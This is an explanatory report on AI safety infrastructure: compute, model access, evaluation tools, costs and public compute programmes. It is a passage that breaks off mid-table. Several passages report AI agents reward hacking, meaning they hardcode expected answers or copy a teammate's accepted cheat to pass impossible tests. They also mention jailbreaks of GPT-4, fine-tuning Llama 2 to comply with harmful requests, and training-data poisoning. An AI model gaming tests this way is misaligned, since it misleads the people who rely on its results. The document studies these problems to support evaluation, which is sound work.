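# Computing power, evaluation tools and monitoring as infrastructure for AI safety

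## What is AI safety infrastructure, and why does safety work depend on it?

AI safety infrastructure is the technical equipment people need to find out whether an AI system is dangerous and to monitor it once it is in use. It consists of computing power, access to models, software for testing them, and systems that record what they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Checking for either requires experiments, which need much of the same equipment as building AI. Most of that equipment belongs to a few technology companies, some of which also build the models that most need checking.

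### What one experiment needs

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a single-author paper, reports an experiment of this sort. It tested whether AI agents, meaning models that plan and use tools with little human direction, would cheat on programming problems, and whether the cheating would spread from one agent to another. Researchers call this kind of cheating, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, reward hacking. Each problem came with a test that had one wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade the agents to change the tests or to write code aimed at particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat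 marked as accepted.

Both numbers come from a single OpenAI model, but across all 17 experiments Vaid used six commercial models (five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) and two small ones that anyone can download. The commercial models ran on hardware outside Vaid's control for a fee per request, while the small ones ran on a single NVIDIA L4, a modest data-centre chip. Each agent got a private copy of the problem and five tools (list the files, read one, write one, run the visible tests, submit), with a limit of 20 tool calls. An arrangement like this serves as a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a model can act without touching real systems.

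The experiment also needed software to hand out the problems, run the tests and decide which agents had cheated. The problems came from ImpossibleBench, a published set. The cheating detector was new, and in the opening experiment only 78 percent of the submissions it flagged were real cheats. After a revision, the figure rose above 99 percent. Vaid could measure this only because the submissions had been saved and other language models could reread them without knowing which condition each came from. The last requirement was therefore storage for the plans fixed in advance, what each agent submitted, and the result.

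These needs fall into four kinds of infrastructure. The chips are compute. Permission and a technical way to use someone else's model are model access. The sandbox, the problems and the scoring software are evaluation tools. The stored submissions belong to monitoring and records, which for a model already in public use means logs of what users ask and what the model does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists similar needs from its own work: a safe place to run unvetted code, controlled and traceable connections to the companies whose models it tests, chips for hosting other models itself, and working methods that connect these.

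### Weights, compute and access

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network affect one another. A large language model has billions of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples, and inference is running the trained model to get an output. Both require computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs).

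Computing use is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents that operate a computer notice dangers in long tasks, took about 672 GPU-hours on four NVIDIA A40 chips, equivalent to running all four for a week. It also took about 5,000 yuan (roughly $700) in fees for commercial models. This covered only inference, not training. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, took about 90 GPU-hours on faster A100 chips and 200,000 requests to models. Different types of chip do different amounts of work in an hour, so these totals give only an order of magnitude.

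Those requests went through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The model stays on the provider's machines and only the output comes back. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect or change the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Outsiders get white-box access most easily from open-weight models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for these models: the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only as a hosted service.

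Experimenters can read the activations of a model they download, but not those of a model they reach only through an API, which limits the questions they can investigate. Vaid suspected that agents copied an accepted cheat because they took the acceptance as permission. To look for evidence of this in Llama-3.1-8B, a downloadable model, Vaid built a probe, a simple detector that reads activations. On the probe's scale, 0 stood for working alone and 1 for an explicit statement that cheating was allowed. Agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The error ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence. Vaid could not take the same measurement for the OpenAI model that accounted for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents in the study, because Vaid reached that model through an API.

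Black-box users may not know for certain which model version they are testing. *LPS-Bench* accessed the GPT, Gemini and Claude models through third-party gateways and could not verify the exact versions, so an exact repeat of its runs can't be guaranteed.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) provides a grid for classifying this work. The rows are six capacities: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation (turning principles and laws into technical procedures) and ecosystem monitoring (following how the field develops). The columns are four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Much of safety infrastructure falls under access, which includes the provision of compute, third-party access to models, and access to user logs. Evaluation tools fall under assessment, and confirming from outside what a company's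 chips are doing falls under verification, in the compute column. The grid leaves out technical work that directly makes models safer, so it covers the means of examining and governing AI systems, which is close to the sense of infrastructure used here.

### Who holds what

The developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, have the most computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million NVIDIA H100 chips, with an uncertainty range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. The median estimates for Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI lab are between 1 and 1.6 million, and SpaceXAI's is about 0.6 million. Developers of closed models also hold the models' weights and usage records. Even inside these labs, safety research competes for chips with paying customers and with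 research on stronger models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this trade-off. The developers also cannot evaluate their own products independently.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which sell computing over the internet. Google and Meta both use and own AI chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Cloud providers typically already collect high-level data on their customers and workloads, as Reuel and colleagues note, but it remains unclear whether they could use it to classify workloads reliably without invading customers' privacy. The data would also reveal little about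 how a model behaves.

Government institutes have public money, technical staff and some official standing. The UK's AISI spent two years building its testing systems and can host the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. It still needs developers' cooperation to test closed models, as well as continued backing in the UK. Founders Pledge, an organisation that directs charitable donations, judges that political support for maintaining the UK's safety infrastructure has weakened.

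Third-party auditors are organisations independent of the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. They bring skill and test suites. METR and Apollo Research are two of the better known, and a few auditors have worked as embedded evaluators at companies. Good tests can be expensive to build, even before anyone runs a model on them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp described a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

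Academics can choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they may have little compute for a study, as Vaid's single chip illustrates. Many small developers build products on a larger company's model. They know their users and can keep their own logs, but they cannot inspect the underlying model if it is closed. Participants in the discussions reported in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) stressed that access to compute, tools and shared resources affects who can build, evaluate and contest open AI systems.

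### Why share it, and why markets may supply too little

The simplest argument for sharing safety tools is that building one takes far more work than copying it, which takes almost none. AISI observes that much of the infrastructure behind serious evaluation is "developed from scratch by every team" that attempts it. Apollo Research gave up its in-house software after a three-month trial of Inspect, AISI's free evaluation framework. Vaid reused the ImpossibleBench problems instead of writing new ones.

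Sharing also makes results comparable, which many results in the research on cheating are not. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a separate test built from 154 programming problems. On nine of them, where the official tests rejected some valid answers, OpenAI's coding agent (running GPT-5) wrote the expected answers into its code 44 percent of the time, and Anthropic's (running Claude Sonnet 4) did so 33 percent of the time. ImpossibleBench had found rates of about 0 and 5 percent for the same two models. Nine problems is a tiny sample, and Gabor and colleagues suspect that models are more likely to hardcode a valid answer than a wrong one.

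Results are even harder to compare when a company keeps its tests private. Anthropic reported that its classifier flagged 14 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking, but it did not release the problems or the tests and gave few details of the classifier. Gabor and colleagues' automated judge flagged 4.5 percent under a strict definition, and 25.3 percent when they also counted shortcuts that handle many of the test cases without solving the problem. Anthropic's figure lies between the two, and outsiders cannot tell which one it should be compared with. Common formats for reporting results would help with part of this problem. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of some 400 members, has built a data standard for reporting evaluation results, which the US government's testing body, CAISI, has adopted, according to Founders Pledge.

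Once a test is public, however, its questions can end up in training data, and scores then rise without any gain in ability. Many frontier models now score highly on routine cybersecurity tests, and Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that if every model reached 95 percent on a test, the companies might be training on it. Test questions therefore often become less useful when shared freely, unlike sandboxes and scoring software.

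Economists would call openly published evaluation software a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others out. A private good is both, and a public good is neither. By these definitions, a GPU-hour is a private good. Access to a closed model is excludable by design, and it also becomes rivalrous when several testers share one capped connection.

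Markets tend to supply too little of a public good, because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit and everyone else can wait for someone to pay. Blomquist and colleagues apply this to AI safety as a whole, because the company that takes precautions bears the costs while the benefits spread. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about exploratory safety research, whose costs come early and whose findings leak to competitors, and treats public grants as essential. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) formally models one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety, since it is not fully paid for the value its investment creates. The competing firms, however, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, so the shortfall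 need not appear everywhere in the supply chain.

All of this is theory, and none of it measures how much infrastructure is missing. The theory also has a standard exception, since a party with enough at stake may provide a public good alone and let others benefit. Blomquist and colleagues think states might do this, and the British government's decision to give away its evaluation software looks like an example. Not all of the infrastructure has to be public. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* favours a market of evaluation developers, supported by public tools, accreditation, and brokers who connect evaluators with AI companies.

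### The checked own the means of checking

Even with free software, testers need access to the model. Testing before release depends on companies volunteering that access, and outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes got days with a new model when they used to get weeks. Often they shared a single connection with other testers and reached its usage cap before they could finish a thorough evaluation. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the short testing periods and limited connections to the voluntary arrangement: "you have to stay on their good side." This gives an auditor a reason to go easy on the company, even if nobody asks them to.

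The companies also have reasons to limit outside access. Model weights are valuable and would be dangerous if leaked, and each additional person with deep access makes a leak more likely. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy expects rising security requirements to make outside access even harder. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that secure facilities and procedures could allow much deeper scrutiny with limited loss of security, and that existing ones fall short of what is possible. If that is right, much of the obstacle is a lack of will and money, which engineering alone will not fix.

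More compute would let outsiders run larger studies on open-weight models, but it would not give them access to closed ones. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. The developer controls all three. Timing may be the hardest to negotiate. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in remarks quoted by Axios that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing, before any release. If he is right, outside testers would have to start work while the model is still in training, before even the developer knows what it has built.

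## How much computing power does safety work take, and what does it cost?

Testers who have access to a model and enough time with it still have to pay for computing. A single test run can cost a few dollars, while a broad comparison of agents with enough repeats to be reliable can cost hundreds of thousands. Most of the difference comes from how much text the model processes and how often testers repeat the test.

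### What drives the cost of each kind of work

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses, so compute grows with model size and text length. Testers who use a model through an API pay per million tokens, and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, reports on its page *GPT-6 Astra (max)* that running this OpenAI model through nine evaluations cost $3,013.30. The model generated 42 million tokens, which at $50 per million accounts for about $2,100 of the total.

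Simple question-and-answer tests are easy to shrink. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), researchers cut the compute for HELM, a large test suite from 2022, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. Shrinking works less well for safety tests that look for rare failures. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 100 answers has less than a 10 percent chance of including any misbehavior.

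Agent tests use far more tokens, because an agent works in many steps and the model usually receives the whole history again at each step. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens agents needed with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work.

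Testers normally cap the tokens per attempt to control costs, and a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised its cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

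To read a model's activations, researchers need its weights loaded on chips that they or a cooperating host control. The computation is ordinary inference, but storage can become a problem. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each of which represents a token with 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, saving them all takes 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 TB for a million tokens. Researchers can avoid most of this storage by saving only a few layers or a few tokens. Training a probe on the saved numbers takes little computing power.

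Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new examples. It takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight. Memory use rises even more. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight itself, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. Low-rank adaptation needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

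Some researchers deliberately train models with known flaws, such as a hidden unwanted behavior, to test whether their detection methods can find them. Fine-tuning is often enough to create one such model. The cost comes from training many versions, since a convincing study needs several flaws, several training recipes, and clean models for comparison. Five flaws, three recipes and three random starting points already require 45 training runs. Costs add up similarly in The Well, a benchmark for scientific models. Training one model takes 12 hours on one H100 chip, but testing one new design takes 80 such runs, or 960 GPU-hours, which Hugging Face prices at about $2,400.

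### Two worked examples

The first example is the memory needed to host a very large open-weight model. A parameter stored at 8 bits takes one byte, so a trillion parameters take 1,000 GB. A chip such as the H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding the parameters alone takes at least 13 chips. The model also needs working memory for intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. Since these chips usually come in servers of eight, a team would probably rent 16.

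At the $2.50 per H100-hour that Hugging Face assumed in April 2026, 16 chips cost $40 an hour, or $6,720 a week, even when nobody is using the model. Storing the weights at 16 bits would raise the minimum to 25 chips. Fine-tuning every weight, at 16 bytes of memory each, would require about 200 chips, at a cost of about $500 an hour. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the amount of arithmetic but not the memory required.

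The second example is an agent evaluation with 100 tasks, 10 attempts per task, and 2 million tokens per attempt. It uses 2 billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at an illustrative flat price of $5 per million.

Actual prices are higher for output tokens than for input tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). If 90 percent of the 2 billion tokens were input and 10 percent output, the evaluation would cost $22,400.

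Agents usually cost much less than that, because providers heavily discount text they have already processed and kept in a cache. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists cached input at $0.20 per million tokens. If 95 percent of the tokens were cached input, 4 percent new input and 1 percent output, the bill would be about $1,800, excluding any surcharge for storing text in the cache.

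That mix is a guess, but AISI's costs are in the same range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Two billion tokens at that rate would cost $1,700. The same number of tokens from open-weight models would cost $920 with GLM-5.2 and about $24 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at their developers' advertised prices. So the flat $5 is too high for a long agent run with good caching and too low for one without it.

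Prices can also change between planning a study and running it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Astra's successor, released in November, cost a fifth less.

### What evaluators have actually paid

One of the best-documented costs is for a public comparison of AI agents, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a later total of about $46,000 for 242 runs, each testing one agent on one benchmark. That paper used the leaderboard's own data, which had grown in the meantime, although Hugging Face calls the result an independent reproduction.

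Costs vary widely around the averages, and higher spending often didn't improve results. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5 percent of the tasks right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6 percent. In most of Kapoor and colleagues' comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists costs from about $17,000 to $50,000 for a test built on unfamiliar games, and the model was cheapest to test at its highest effort setting. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that inconsistent cost accounting distorts comparisons between agents.

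Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network, is among the most demanding tests with a published price. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break in, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The table compares these figures with those for other tests. RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench measure how well agents can do AI research.

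| Test | What the price covers | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber tasks | One attempt, capped at 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most | AISI |
| Zero Energy | One successful break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 (median) | Constantin |
| GAIA | One agent, all tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
| RE-Bench | Seven research problems, up to 8 hours each on 1 to 6 H100s | $140 to $840 | Hugging Face |
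| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each on one A10 chip | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers, including grading | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |

Most of these prices cover a single run, which is weak evidence about an agent whose results vary. On a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60 percent on one run to 25 percent when it must succeed eight times in a row. Hugging Face estimates that repeating the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

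Evaluators can save some of this money. Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 without much effect on the rankings. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a free tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. It saved 57 to 97 percent of the planned trials, though this was measured on mathematics, science and writing benchmarks rather than long agent runs. The tool requires extra data when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, since a rare success may be what a safety test is meant to find.

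### The gap between universities and companies

Older figures on this gap cover model size and where researchers work. A 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, which Hugging Face cites, found that industry's models were 29 times as large as academic ones in 2021. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Neither figure measures compute directly, and both predate today's agents.

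For 2026, the comparison must rely on company estimates and individual studies. If OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, as Epoch AI estimates, its chips could do the 672 GPU-hours of work behind LPS-Bench in under two seconds. The $40,000 spent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would rent about 16,000 H100-hours, equal to about 34 seconds of OpenAI's capacity. These ratios exaggerate the gap in safety research, since companies use most of their chips for other things. Public computing programmes exist partly to narrow that gap.

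The gap used to matter mainly for training, but evaluation is now expensive too. Running six models through PaperBench three times each would cost more than $150,000. OpenAI made a reduced version that skips running the code, because many groups could not afford the full one.

### Is compute the main constraint?

Hugging Face argues that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach a technical limit. The figures above support this for large comparisons with many repeats, but not for every kind of safety work. Zero Energy is a counterexample. Multiplying the median costs by the number of successful runs (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra) gives less than $7,000, but AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

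Specialist time can cost more than chips elsewhere too. METR collected 71 attempts by experts, each limited to eight hours, to set a human standard for RE-Bench. That is up to 568 hours of expert work for a test whose chips cost at most $840 per pass. These figures show only how much expert time a test takes, so it is harder to say whether the field is short of suitable people.

Running existing tests also takes substantial engineering. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared software, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and running it one task at a time could take several more weeks. Their software spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the running time to hours. Even then, companies broke existing agents by changing their APIs without warning, and some providers swapped the model behind an unchanged name. The team also found leaked test data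 in one agent's instructions and had to discard results it had already paid for.

Safety work can also be limited by access that ordinary customers cannot buy. According to Constantin, AISI had four days in November to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with the model's protections against cyber misuse disabled. Compute is most likely to be the bottleneck for long agent tests with many repeats and for retraining very large open-weight models. For a new kind of test, the bottleneck is more likely to be engineering and specialist time, and for studying the internals of a closed model, it is permission.

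### Which work needs a frontier model

Evaluators have to test each frontier model to know how dangerous it is. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run that finished. Tests on the older model would have given false reassurance about the newer one. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the tests also need large token budgets.

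Teams can usually start with models of a few billion parameters when they develop a probe, debug a sandbox or train a flawed model, and pay for larger models only once the method works. They still have to test the method on the larger models, because behaviour does not change smoothly from one model to the next. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

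Research that needs both strong abilities and white-box access can use large open-weight models. On AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Researchers can inspect and retrain such a model without asking its developer, if they can pay for the chips needed to hold it in memory.

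## Where can researchers outside the large AI companies get computing power?

Researchers who cannot pay for chips can apply for free computing time. A few charities and governments run small programmes that offer it specifically for safety research. The operators of the large public supercomputers accept all kinds of AI research and choose projects mainly for their scientific or economic value. AI and cloud companies also give away credits for their services.

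### A cluster reserved for safety research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco, runs a cluster (a group of linked servers) that researchers may use only for safety work. Its main website says the cluster has 256 A100 chips, but its technical documentation, *CAIS Compute Cluster*, lists only 80, in ten Oracle Cloud servers of eight chips each. The documentation is probably newer, since the login guide, *Getting Started*, shows a sample session from February 2025. An organisation that uses a cloud provider's servers can cut back easily, but CAIS does not explain the difference, which could reflect a lack of money, a lack of demand or something else.

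The smaller cluster can't support some work on the largest open-weight models. Fine-tuning every weight of a trillion-parameter model takes roughly 200 chips, which the larger cluster had. At the same ratio, 80 chips are enough for a model of about 400 billion parameters, and only if one team uses the whole cluster.

Most outside researchers probably can't get access to the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster now. The form for new applicants, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, is closed, and it was primarily for professors when it was open. According to the main website, researchers who already hold an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, can still ask for access by email. Existing users can also propose new projects.

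The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies* require staff to approve each project before it starts and allow its leader to add up to four collaborators. Approval lasts until one of three review points a year, which fall just after the main machine-learning conference deadlines. Teams that want to keep their access must report on their research. Approved projects have no cap on GPU-hours and are limited mainly by the queue, where the scheduling program Slurm gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips. Jobs need special permission to run for more than 48 hours. Reserving chips may be impossible in the weeks before a conference deadline, when demand is high.

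CAIS lists about 50 papers that used the cluster. One showed that an automated method could bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other models. Another tested the trustworthiness of GPT models and won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. This is a substantial output for a cluster of this size, but the list does not show how many GPU-hours each paper used or whether the research could have been done without the cluster. At least one paper probably didn't need it, since it showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with almost all harmful requests.

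### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK government's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is far larger than the 80-chip CAIS cluster. Its main machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, which are faster than the CAIS cluster's. It can supply as many chip-hours in five and a half days as the CAIS cluster can in a year. The programme started with Isambard-AI and a second machine, Dawn, at the University of Cambridge. In October 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, removed Dawn from its entry-level route and added Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine.

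UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes that entry-level route, called Gateway. Researchers from universities, companies and other UK organisations can apply. A member of the delivery team places each application in one of three tiers, based on whether the use of AI is new, what the project will produce, and whether it supports government priorities such as the industrial strategy. Applications in the top tier get computing hours first, with priority for people who have never used AIRR. When there are too few hours for everyone in a tier, UKRI chooses partly by lottery. Successful applicants can expect to wait about a month. Safety is not a criterion, although the suggested topics include resistance to attacks and explainable algorithms.

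Once users are approved, the national portal sets up their accounts, storage and permissions within seconds, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. Users submit jobs to Isambard-AI through Slurm, as they do at CAIS.

In November 2026 the government published a baseline evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics, covering its set-up and first period of operation. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that the evaluation draws on project counts, a survey of users and a world ranking of supercomputers. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. The vast majority of users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable"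 for a government project.

The survey covered people who had received free computing time, so it can't show what rejected applicants lost or how much of the work would have happened anyway. A companion report estimates that public spending on AI compute returns six pounds in economic value for every pound spent, but this is weak evidence about its effect on safety.

The evidence on demand is mixed. London Economics found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, but that demand was starting to approach it as the government allotted more time to start-ups. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports close to 4,000 users and says that every call for access has been oversubscribed. Both findings can be true if the calls offered fewer hours than the machine could supply, or if demand grew after the evaluation period.

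A separate government-commissioned study by the consultancy Technopolis is harder to reconcile with the rest. It estimates current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and forecasts 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even the lower current estimate is more than twice what OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents could supply in a year. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 percent of UK demand, but Isambard-AI running continuously would supply only about 0.1 percent of those hours. The 15 percent may therefore reflect the number of users, not the amount of computing they need. Technopolis acknowledges that its survey probably overrepresented people who already used the national machines.

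Nobody appears to have published the share of AIRR time that goes to safety research, but some safety projects have used it. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted documents in a model's training data. They found that a few hundred documents were enough to compromise a model, far fewer than they had expected. A second AISI project examined whether the way training texts portray AI affects how a model later behaves. Both projects needed control over the training data, which researchers do not get when they use a finished model through an API.

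Another project on the same machine has used more than half a million GPU-hours to study how much language models generalise from their training data and how much they memorise it, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. The CAIS cluster would take about 260 days to supply that many GPU-hours.

### The US National AI Research Resource

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) matches researchers with computers, models and data that belong to federal agencies, universities and companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and connected about 900 research teams and educators with these resources in its first two and a half years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, lists more than 25 private partners.

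In September 2026 the NSF established an operations center for NAIRR, with up to $35 million over five years. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They are responsible for coordinating the providers, building a single national portal, and training and supporting users. The call for proposals, as summarised in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, excludes direct research and the purchase of infrastructure, so the money cannot buy chips and NAIRR's capacity still depends on what its partners choose to contribute.

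That capacity is hard to measure. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post by a company that sells grant-writing software, puts the total at about 3.77 exaflops, or 3.77 billion billion calculations a second. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that NAIRR users could use only part of some machines in the pilot, such as the Delta supercomputer, and that it was unclear how large that part was. A total that counts whole machines will therefore overstate what researchers can use.

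Getting access is fairly quick. The NAIRR Pilot accepts proposals of under three pages at any time, and peer reviewers assess them about once a month. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says applicants who submit by the 15th of one month usually get a decision by the end of the next month. If a good project asks for more than a machine can provide, staff may move it to another machine. Researchers who only want to test their code can make a smaller start-up request, which the NAIRR Pilot (2025) aims to award within two weeks. Each provider then queues jobs on its own system.

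Granted lists US universities, nonprofits, government agencies, and small companies with federal grants as eligible. Graduate students can apply with a letter from their adviser. Users must publish their results and make their products publicly available. Most academics would do so anyway, but this requirement could be a problem for safety tests whose details would help an attacker.

Safety was prominent when the NAIRR Pilot began. Its *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* for the first round, in 2024, emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including the testing and evaluation of AI systems. The first 35 projects included investigations of language model safety, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. By September 2026, "interpretability, security and trust" was one of four broad goals, alongside faster discovery,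 a larger AI workforce and wider use of computing resources. No figure seems to exist for safety's share of NAIRR either.

### Company credits and newer programmes

Companies provide some of NAIRR's resources. *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide from Research Computing at the University of California, Riverside, lists API credits for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. NVIDIA contributes at least four of its DGX servers to a project for at least a month, which comes to about 23,000 GPU-hours at eight chips per server. Selected teams can also work directly with a provider on a larger scale, in some cases with thousands of chips.

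AI companies also run their own credit schemes. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, has offered up to $1,000 per project, but the example agent evaluation in the previous section would cost about $1,800 even with heavy caching. API credits also give only black-box access, and they may come from the company whose model the researcher wants to criticise.

The Alignment Project gives researchers both money and compute. AISI and an international group of funders launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million for research and up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon. Individual grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million. All of the support goes to research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, so this is one of the few programmes where the share going to safety is clear.

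Two other public efforts have broader aims. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, created a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cluster meant to support safe and equitable AI. The consortium's report is due by January 2027, and funding depends on later budgets. The European Union's AI factories are centres built around public supercomputers, where start-ups, small companies and researchers can get computing time and technical help. The EU also plans gigafactories with around 100,000 advanced chips each, about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI has. Industrial competitiveness is a central aim of both EU programmes, and neither has published a share of computing power set aside for safety research.

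The table compares a single award from each of the three main programmes. The dollar values use the previous section's rate of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

| Programme | Who may apply | What one award gives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS cluster | Safety researchers, now only those with a Schmidt Sciences grant if they are new | Four or eight months, with no cap on GPU-hours | Center for AI Safety |
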